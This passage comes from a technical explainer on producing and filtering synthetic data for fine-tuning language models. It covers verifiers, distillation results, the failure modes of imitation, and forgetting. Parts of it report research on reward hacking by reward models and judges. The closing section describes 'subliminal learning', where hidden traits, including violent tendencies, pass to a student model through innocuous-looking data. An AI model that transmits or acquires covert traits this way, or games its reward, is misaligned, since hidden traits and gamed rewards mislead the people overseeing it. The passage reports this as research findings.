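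A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. An invalid proof is very unlikely to pass, but someone first has to translate the problem into that language, and the checker can't verify that the translation is faithful. If a translation error turns a theorem about even numbers into one about numbers that are both even and odd, a trivial proof will pass, because no such numbers exist.

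Stories and advice have no answer key, so developers may use a reward model to score them. Reward models can favour features that often accompany good answers, such as length. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by making the preferred and rejected answers in its reward model's training data similar in length. Even so, in one RL run the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. Rejection sampling optimises less strongly against a reward model than RL does, but picking the highest-scoring of many answers can favour the same flaws.

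A language model can also grade answers against written criteria, which suits tasks such as following format instructions or drafting a memo, but its grades can be inconsistent. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) had a judge score 1,000 answers 16 times each. All 16 runs agreed on every criterion for only 24% of the answers. RL with this judge still worked well, probably because random errors largely cancel out over many examples. These errors do more harm if a developer keeps sampling until an answer passes, since each retry is another chance for the judge to pass a wrong answer.

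Consistent bias is worse. The same researchers trained another judge on correct solutions from one model family and incorrect solutions from a second family that wrote shorter answers. The judge learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness, although its written reasoning looked like careful mathematics. The researchers noticed because its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving. Balancing the sources fixed the problem.

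### Why a verdict adds information

Suppose a teacher model answers a problem eight times, giving 15 in five answers and 12 in the other three. If an answer key shows that 12 is right, developers can discard the five wrong answers and train a student model on only the other three. The student then benefits from the key as well as the teacher, because the eight answers alone may not show that 12 is right.

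Li and colleagues describe this with the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data cannot increase the information it holds about its source. Let $X$ be the truth about the task, $D$ the data, $S$ the verifier's verdicts and $Z$ the trained model. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The last term is what the verdicts reveal about the task beyond what the data already contains. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit. It carries about 0.88 bits if the teacher is right 30% of the time, but only 0.08 if the teacher is right 99% of the time, so checking very easy problems adds little.

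If a judge has no outside reference, the last term can fall to zero. In one of the researchers' experiments, a judge that generated its own criteria and trained on its earlier verdicts became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the answers stayed the same.

The theory ignores the computation needed to derive a result. If the data already includes a program and its tests, running them adds no information in this formal sense, because the text determines the results. But a model often can't work out the test results by reading the text, so they are still useful.

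A teacher model's answers also give a different student model outside information, so distillation can work without a verifier. A model that trains on its own answers needs a verifier more. This fits Meta's experience with Llama 3, whose largest model did not improve from training on its own code until Meta checked the programs by running them.

### DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 examples

After a first round of reinforcement learning on R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek had the model generate several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones for further training. It checked some responses with fixed rules and had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compare others with reference answers. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because it was hard to read.

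This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. For these, DeepSeek reused part of V3's SFT data and had V3 write some reasoning before the answer where that seemed useful, but not for a greeting like "hello". Human annotators checked the outputs.

| Domain | Examples | Share | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
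| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 100% | 5,355 |

The set has about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of creating its SFT data at $10,000, or a little over a cent per example. That figure excludes the cost of annotators and of the far more expensive RL that produced the teacher.

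DeepSeek then trained six smaller open models on the set, using only SFT. The table compares four of them with R1 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
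| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Llama, 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 65.9% |

The smallest model beat GPT-4o at mathematics by a wide margin, though not at code. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL and no distillation. It scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. At this size, training on a strong teacher's reasoning therefore worked much better than RL alone. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include a student trained on unfiltered answers, so its results don't show how much the checking contributed.

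### A thousand examples or a million

Two projects soon got strong results from far smaller sets. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a Google reasoning model answer 59,029 questions. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions whose answers had long reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%.

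A model judge rated only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers as correct. The researchers allowed errors on purpose because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. A wrong solution to a hard problem can still contain many good steps and useful attempts to check them.

Selection seemed to matter more. Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7% on AIME, and training on 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7%. The selected set gave 50%, and the full 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full set, so the experiment can't rule out a considerable benefit from more data.

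In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions. They kept only problems that strong reasoning models often failed, and chose correct solutions with clear steps and frequent checks. Training on these raised the same Qwen model's AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. The two projects' scores for the model before this training differ by 10 points, so comparing their final scores means little.

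Ye and colleagues also compared training on 500 easy problems with training on 500 problems from past AIME contests. R1 wrote the solutions to both sets. The harder set scored about 16 points higher on AIME 2024. Part of that gain may come from practising on the same kind of contest, but the harder set also gave the best score on MATH-500. The base model mattered even more. An older Qwen model of the same size, with less mathematics in its pretraining, reached only 10.0% on AIME after training on the same 817 examples. The small sets therefore seem to make existing abilities easier to use, but they can't replace missing pretraining.

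*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out which steps help. Each changed one part of the process and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples.

One study tested answer filtering by generating 63,200 answers, applying a filter and training on 31,600 of those that passed. Training on answers checked by a GPT model gave an average score of 61.4 on maths tests, compared with 64.8 for answers chosen at random. Some filters did better in code and science, but none clearly beat training on all the answers, and the researchers left out answer filtering.

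Filtering questions did help. Keeping the questions that a model rated hardest worked best for code, while keeping those with the longest model answers worked best for mathematics and science. The best filters improved results by about 4% in mathematics and 6% in code compared with random selection. The results of all three projects therefore support seeking out harder questions.

They agree less about quantity. In OpenThoughts, results kept improving as the datasets grew, and the final version had 1.2 million examples, with 16 answers to each question. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Guha and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on the OpenThoughts data, LIMO's data and an improved version of s1's, and the OpenThoughts data gave the best results. A few hundred excellent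 examples can greatly improve a strong 32-billion-parameter base model, but a smaller model seems to need many more.

One possible reason checking the answers didn't help is that the teacher was much stronger than the student, so even the teacher's failed attempts were worth imitating. The filter may also have removed the hardest problems along with the errors. *OpenThoughts* doesn't test either explanation directly, and the result could be different with a weaker teacher.

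### Results from 2026

The newest comparable experiment on answer filtering, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (July 2026), compares training on all of a teacher's steps in agent tasks with training only on attempts that passed a filter. Filtering by outcome had mixed effects on accuracy, and the researchers could not conclude that discarding failures helps. Cutting off the ends of long attempts worked better. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, keeping only the teacher's first five steps removed 2.2% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

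Other developers still filter heavily. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports keeping 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 reasoning examples, or 58%, after checks on structure, answer quality and the usefulness of the reasoning. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes removing incorrect answers, then favouring correct ones that the student model rates as fairly improbable, because it has more to learn from them.

Some filters assess the reasoning as well as the final answer. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds that R1 often switches between ideas without developing any of them far, and that models trained on its solutions do the same. Matching final answers can't detect this, so the researchers propose removing the solutions that branch most often.

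Choosing hard problems doesn't always help either. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), about a model that reads both images and text, reports that filtering by difficulty and by length made results worse. The developers blamed the loss of variety and kept all 583,000 examples.

### Duplicates and leaked test questions

If the same question appears 50 times in a training set, it gets 50 times the weight of a question that appears once. An exact filter removes identical copies, while a fuzzy filter also removes questions with nearly the same wording. Developers usually apply these filters to questions rather than answers, because they may want several different answers to each question. In *OpenThoughts*, neither filter had a consistent effect on scores. Removing duplicates is still important before splitting data into training and test sets.

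Questions from public benchmarks are a more serious problem, because a model trained on the answers will score misleadingly high. Most developers look for $n$-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens) in the training data that also occur in the test. DeepSeek removed text sharing 10-grams with test questions or their solutions, and took its SFT mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023. Muennighoff and colleagues used 8-grams, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) uses 14-grams.

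Filtering on shorter $n$-grams catches more copies of test questions but also removes more unrelated examples that share a stock phrase. If someone changes every tenth word of a test question, the longest unchanged run is nine words, so an 8-gram filter would catch the copy but 10-gram and 14-gram filters would miss it. All three would probably miss a full paraphrase or a translation. Because of this gap, which DeepSeek acknowledges, a test written after the training data was collected is better evidence of ability.

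### How many examples to read

Automatic filters miss problems that nobody expected, so someone should read a random sample of the accepted examples. If a share $e$ of them is faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault in $n$ examples is $1-(1-e)^n$. Setting that chance to 95% gives a simple rule:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{e}$$

| Share of faulty examples | Examples to read |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
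| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a developer reads 59 examples and finds no faults, the true error rate is probably below 5%, assuming the developer recognises every fault. A developer who notices only half of the faults needs to read about twice as many examples to support the same conclusion.

Estimating an error rate takes more reading than finding out whether there are errors. Measuring a rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 examples. Each type of task needs its own sample, because a small category can be full of errors without affecting the overall rate much. Reading some rejected examples may also show that the verifier is discarding good answers written in an unusual way.

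### Easy problems survive

Rejection sampling changes the mix of problems even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 easy, 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard problems, and the teacher tries each one eight times:

| Difficulty | Solved per try | Correct answers | Share of correct answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7,200 | 72% | 1,000 |
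| Medium | 30% | 2,400 | 24% | 942 |
| Hard | 5% | 400 | 4% | 337 |

Hard problems made up a third of the original set but account for only 4% of the correct answers. Keeping one correct answer per problem raises their share to 15%, but two-thirds of the hard problems still have no correct answer. The teacher has a 94% chance of solving a medium problem and would need about 56 tries to have the same chance on a hard one. With that many tries, an imperfect verifier would also accept more wrong answers.

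A model may fail to solve a problem even with more tries at the same settings. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tests the effect of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Some problems that a model couldn't solve at one temperature, it could solve at another. When more samples at one temperature no longer helped a small Qwen model, using several temperatures let it solve two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025.

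Developers can also drop easy problems before generating any answers. *MMVistaReason* (2026) describes keeping only problems that a 4-billion-parameter model failed on all four attempts, and sending harder ones to stronger teachers. But the model also tends to fail every attempt when the answer key is wrong. If 20 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys, and the model fails every attempt on those and on 20% of the rest, filtering raises the share of problems with wrong keys from 2% to about 9%.

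*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) presents a model that writes reasoning from a question and its correct answer. The developers keep the reasoning only if it leads the student to the right answer. This could yield reasoning for problems that the teacher never solves by ordinary sampling, but reasoning that simply states the answer at some point could also pass this check.

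None of these methods helps with tasks that have no reliable verifier. Mathematics and code make up 75% of DeepSeek's set, but programming and mathematical calculation made up only about 7% of ChatGPT messages in the 2024–25 sample. Nearly all of DeepSeek's examples have just one exchange, which the developers say may limit R1 in longer conversations. Adding more checkable reasoning can also weaken other skills. *ZGCM-1* reports that too large a share of long reasoning made the model worse at following instructions, so its developers adjusted the mixture until it included enough direct answers.

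## How imitation fails and how the failure shows

Demonstrations can pass every check and still produce a disappointing model. Their effect depends on what the student model already knows, how long it trains, and how it behaves when it continues from its own text instead of the demonstrator's. These failures are easy to miss because the measures developers look at first, such as raters' preferences and the loss, can be misleading.

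### Style without ability

By early 2023, many people believed that a small open model trained on ChatGPT's answers could come close to ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

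But the models had not improved on tests of knowledge, coding or problem solving. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, the conversations made the LLaMA models worse:

| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

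ChatGPT scored 31. Answer format may explain part of these changes, because the test counts exact matches with a short answer. A model that gives long answers can lose points even when it names the right person, and the 6,000 targeted examples trained the model to answer in a few words.

Features of style, such as an opening summary or a bulleted list, appear in thousands of examples, while a particular fact may appear in only one, so it makes sense that a model would learn the style first. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time. The model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One answer about reinforcement learning had ChatGPT's layout, including the closing summary, but was completely wrong.

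A developer can recognise this failure when preference ratings rise while scores on questions with known answers stay flat. Adding more of the same data doesn't help much. In the study by Gudibande and colleagues, ratings soon levelled off as the data grew, but kept improving with larger base models. The remedies are a stronger base model and examples aimed at the skill the model lacks. Developers also need judges who can check the content. The researchers left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

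For mathematics, later work has largely overturned the study's pessimistic conclusion. DeepSeek-R1's distilled models were one example. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports another, in which SFT on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts 3 brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to 60% on AIME 2024.

The main difference is probably that these demonstrations include the teacher's reasoning. A student model can reuse a method for checking an equation on new problems, which it can't do with a fact such as the name of a town. The newer base models were also trained on much more mathematics, and the fine-tuning datasets are far larger. At OpenThoughts 3's average length, 400,000 examples would contain roughly 3 billion tokens, about 20 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used in their largest dataset. They had already found that targeted imitation worked,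 and said that broad imitation would need a better base model or an enormous dataset. Their warning about facts still applies, because a model can't work out an obscure politician's birthplace by reasoning.

### Facts the base model doesn't know

A stronger teacher will often state facts that its student has never learned. Training on them may teach the student to give answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.)

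They first had to test which facts the base model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, could already recall. They asked it each question with ten different sets of sample questions and collected 17 answers each time. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. For example, the model's answers placed the town of Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico and elsewhere, but never in Hubbard County. They then built equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts.

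The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. With half the set unknown, accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs (passes through the data), when it had learned everything, accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. With only unknown facts in the set, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. On questions that the base model had reliably answered, it dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

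The effect was roughly linear. Each additional 10% of the training set that the model learned raised accuracy by about 0.7 points if the facts were known and lowered it by about 0.8 points if they were unknown.

To catch this early, a developer can hold out a few hundred questions that the base model answers correctly and test the model on them after each epoch. If accuracy on these questions falls while accuracy on the training examples rises, the model is losing old facts as it learns new ones.

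Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training when accuracy peaked avoided most of the damage, as did removing facts the model didn't know. But keeping only the best-known facts was too strict, giving 40.5% accuracy compared with 43.6% for training on facts the model sometimes got right.

They also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and longer training no longer reduced its accuracy. It therefore answered about 36% of all the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for the ordinary model at its best. Losing some correct answers to avoid many more false ones would be worthwhile for a medical assistant, but not for a pub quiz.

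The experiments tested one model and used one-line answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three newer models. Training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Without the unknown facts, accuracy held steady.

One experiment compared three explanations for why teaching a model new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. The model may learn a general habit of guessing, it may run out of room so that new facts displace old ones, or new facts may interfere with stored facts about similar things. To tell these apart, the experimenters taught a model the countries of invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the city-like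 names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by at most 4. Names that were partly code had an effect in between.

This is good evidence for interference. If the model had run out of capacity, the codes should have done about as much damage as the city-like names. The results don't rule out the habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess only about places with odd names. Gekhman and colleagues had also found that unknown facts of one kind, such as where places are, did some harm to answers to quite different kinds of questions, such as who founded a company. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mentions the related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

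If the new facts are useful, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. The developer trains the model briefly on known facts, freezes a copy, and continues training with an additional loss that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the copy's. This cut the drop from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the model's attention layers (the parts that combine information from different positions in the text) had a similar benefit, but it suits cases where the new facts are not needed, because the model learned to answer questions while picking up only 1% of those facts.

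Self-distillation and attention-only training also worked on 15,000 Alpaca examples, where new facts are mixed into ordinary answers. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Self-distillation did not lower the model judge's ratings of the answers, but attention-only training lowered them by about 3 points.

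### A rising loss and a better model

Developers normally watch the loss on a validation set of demonstrations left out of training, and the usual advice is to stop when this loss starts to rise. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's validation loss rose after one epoch, but they trained for 16 because its reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. They chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score.

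The loss measures how much probability the model gives to the one answer in the demonstration. Suppose a demonstration names a bakery "Crumb", and the model gives that name a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.3. After more training, it gives "Crumb" 2% and another name 80%. The loss rises to 3.9, even though the other name is just as good.

Loss can be a misleading measure even when a question has only one right answer. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes ordinary language models that overfit during pretraining. Their loss rose on both the right and the wrong options of multiple-choice questions, but it rose more on the wrong ones, so the models kept getting better at choosing the right option.

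Agents can show the same pattern. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 50 epochs on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. Validation loss was lowest within the first few epochs, but the success rate could keep rising until much later, even on tasks harder than those in training. Some runs also got suddenly worse late in training, so training for longer is risky too.

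InstructGPT's 16 epochs are not a good general rule. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which the loss began to rise after about two epochs and the score on the trained task stopped improving. The models also got worse at tasks outside the training data. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on customer support scored 0.78 before training, 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half the settings, but stayed flat when models were trained on tasks such as extracting information.

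InstructGPT started from a base model that couldn't yet follow instructions well, so it had less of this ability to lose. Its human ratings also might not have revealed a loss of factual knowledge, as the imitation models of 2023 showed. The practical answer is to save a copy after every epoch and compare the copies on the intended task, known facts and a few unrelated skills. A rise in validation loss is a reason to run those tests, but it doesn't show which copy is best.

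### Drift from the demonstrated path

A student trained only on the demonstrator's text hasn't learned to recover from its own mistakes, so errors can build up over a long response. This matters most for long reasoning and agent sessions. A developer can test for it by planting a small error halfway through a solution and comparing how often the student and its teacher detect it.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts. ("On-policy" means that the model being trained wrote the text.) It works in four steps:

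1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and calculates the probability it would have given to each token, given everything the student had written up to that point.
3. Each token gets a score equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely, and the process starts again with the updated student.

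For response tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and prompt $P$, the score is

$$s_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid P, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid P, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the student writes that a pizza should bake for ten "hours". The student gives that word a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.002, so the score is $\log 0.01$, or about −4.6. If both models give the next word the same probability, its score is zero. The negative of this score, averaged over the student's responses, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

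In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from what came before. RL would have given the whole attempt a single low reward, without showing where it went wrong.

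Alibaba's Qwen team compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already gone through ordinary distillation. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

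At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, RL would cost about $36,000 and on-policy distillation about $3,600. The distillation figure excludes the cost of training the teacher model, which the developer may already have.

Thinking Machines then tried to reproduce the result, starting from its model at 60% on AIME. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would take 2 million prompts and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if the teacher still had to write the answers. Both ratios are extrapolated from a trend line, because nobody ran the larger SFT. The company offers the training service it used for the experiment, which gives it an interest in the result.

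Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that NVIDIA used the method on a larger scale for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers. The method can also run on modest equipment. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment on a single eight-chip machine in which a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learned from a teacher version of itself to reason more briefly without losing performance.

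The method works only if the developer can get the teacher's token probabilities, which a company selling access to a closed model may not provide. The student must also sometimes write text that the teacher rates as likely, so SFT usually comes first. *On Policy Distillation* (jianyuh, 2026), a set of notes on a paper about the method's failures, calls the token-by-token signal surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

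Following the teacher isn't always best for the student either. A teacher may start a clever proof that the student can't finish, when a longer but simpler one would have worked. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) therefore proposes weighting each of the teacher's choices by how much it improves the student's expected result. If there is no stronger teacher, a model can sometimes teach itself. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which a copy of the student scores the student's response using extra information, such as a demonstration or feedback on the attempt.

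### Forgetting and narrow learning

Training on new examples can also damage skills that the examples don't use, or teach the model a task so narrowly that it fails when the rules change. RL seems less prone to both problems, and researchers disagree about how much of the difference is due to the method and how much to the data.

The best-known comparison is Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as the prompt explained. A second task was finding the way through city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a version in text and one with images. The table shows the success rate for the card game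 and the share of correct steps for navigation, all under the changed rules:

| Task | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model kept writing "north" when the prompt required "left". Every demonstration used the same rule, so the model could do well in training without reading it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against SFT on uniform data, but weaker evidence against SFT in general. RL also depended on SFT, because the model needed some before it could produce answers in a usable format.

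In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets after SFT and after RL. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated skills such as coding and common sense. At the same level of success on the new task, RL left the old skills almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them considerably.

One explanation for why SFT changes a model more than RL does is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and RL finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model must name any even number, and it currently says "4" 60% of the time, "8" 30% and "9" 10%. RL rewards both "4" and "8", so the model can drop "9" and keep the other two in proportion, at 67% and 33%. The reverse KL divergence from the original model is then about 0.1. If every demonstration says "8", SFT pushes the model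 towards saying only "8". A model that does so is also always correct, but its divergence is about 1.2.

In a small experiment of this kind with images of digits, the forward KL divergence from the original model on the new task predicted forgetting almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.96$). Forward KL weights differences by the original model's probabilities. The fit was weaker for the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$). When the researchers chose demonstrations to keep the digit model as close as possible to its original behavior, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained model did as well as RL. A version of RL that used only correct answers kept its advantage, so learning from wrong answers was not the cause.

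*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that training on the model's own outputs reduces forgetting, but the correlation it found between KL divergence and the loss of other skills was only 0.52. KL divergence would then explain about a quarter of the variation in that loss, so a developer can use it as an easy early warning but still has to rerun the tests of those skills.

On-policy distillation can also repair forgetting. When Thinking Machines trained an assistant on internal company documents, its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but its IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% ordinary chat data in the mix, the IFEval score fell only to 79%, and the company score was 36%. On-policy distillation on general prompts, with the original assistant as the teacher, then brought the IFEval score to 83% and the company score to 41%. Ordinary SFT on a model's own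 answers was not a safe substitute, since it lowered a larger Qwen3 model's IFEval score at every practical learning rate. This is perhaps because each small batch changes the model slightly, so the training answers soon differ from those it would now give.

Several papers instead attribute the weakness to how people have used SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat RL when the training data is suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that many comparisons used uneven data or weak base models, and did not separate keeping old skills from gaining new ones. For models that also read images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the data to close the gap between SFT and RL.

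In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, the most informative reply to that claim, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem scored lower than RL, but RL had used eight attempts per problem. SFT on 39,000 correct attempts nearly matched RL, and adding about 98,000 wrong attempts, for a total of some 138,000, closed the gap. SFT scored higher than RL when it used a set of the same size with 90% of the attempts from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model.

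Wrong attempts can contain many correct steps, as the *s1* examples did, which may explain why they helped. The larger sets also covered more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. Format probably explains part of the gap in the smaller experiments. One SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model must often have failed to give its answer in the expected form.

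*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss instead of the data. It multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token, a one-line code change, and reports better results than standard SFT in mathematics, code and tasks with images. Standard SFT pushes up a token with probability 0.01 with a strength of 0.99, and one with probability 0.5 with a strength of 0.5. The new weights reduce these strengths to about 0.01 and 0.25. Training therefore mostly reinforces tokens that already have a fairly high probability, which should reduce the harm from odd demonstrations but would also make the model slow to learn anything new.

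Improving the data is the more practical remedy when demonstrations are cheap. A developer can vary the rules and formats, include several solutions to each problem, and prefer solutions close to what the student model would generate. But the best mixture in Hou and colleagues' experiment came mostly from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that a developer could have skipped RL altogether.

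## What passes from the generating model to the trained model

Developers usually choose a teacher for a particular skill, but SFT makes the student more likely to reproduce every part of the teacher's answers, including mistakes, recurring phrases, refusals and statements about who built it. The student can also acquire the teacher's preferences from data in which no reader would notice them.

### Style, errors, refusals and names

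Style passes on most reliably, because it appears in almost every example. The 2023 imitation models trained on ChatGPT's outputs used lists almost exactly as often as ChatGPT did. Reasoning patterns also pass on, and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs jumped between ideas as R1 did.

The effect of errors depends on how consistent they are. Nearly half the solutions in the *s1* training set were wrong and the model still improved substantially, so scattered mistakes seem to do limited harm. A mistake the teacher makes every time is probably worse. If the teacher always leaves units out of physics answers, the student's training data will have no examples that include them.

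If a teacher model refuses 1% of harmless requests, a set of 100,000 answers to such requests contains 1,000 needless refusals. LIMA's training set had only 13 refusals of any kind. A filter like Evol-Instruct's would remove many of the needless refusals, but it would also remove refusals that the developer wants.

The loss also applies to first-person statements, just as it does to other text. If the teacher calls itself ChatGPT in the training data, the student will tend to do the same, whoever built it. Such claims are easy to remove from the data by searching for the names of models and companies.

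### Learning to love owls from numbers

Some traits leave nothing to search for. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*, with an experiment in five steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, with up to ten more.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, report that this removed 23% to 38% of the original study's answers, and that the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
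4. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, and learns to imitate the remaining answers through ordinary SFT.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal, using 50 different wordings.

*'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The quotation in the title comes from a related experiment, in which a student picked up violent tendencies from data that never mentioned violence. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through reasoning problems.

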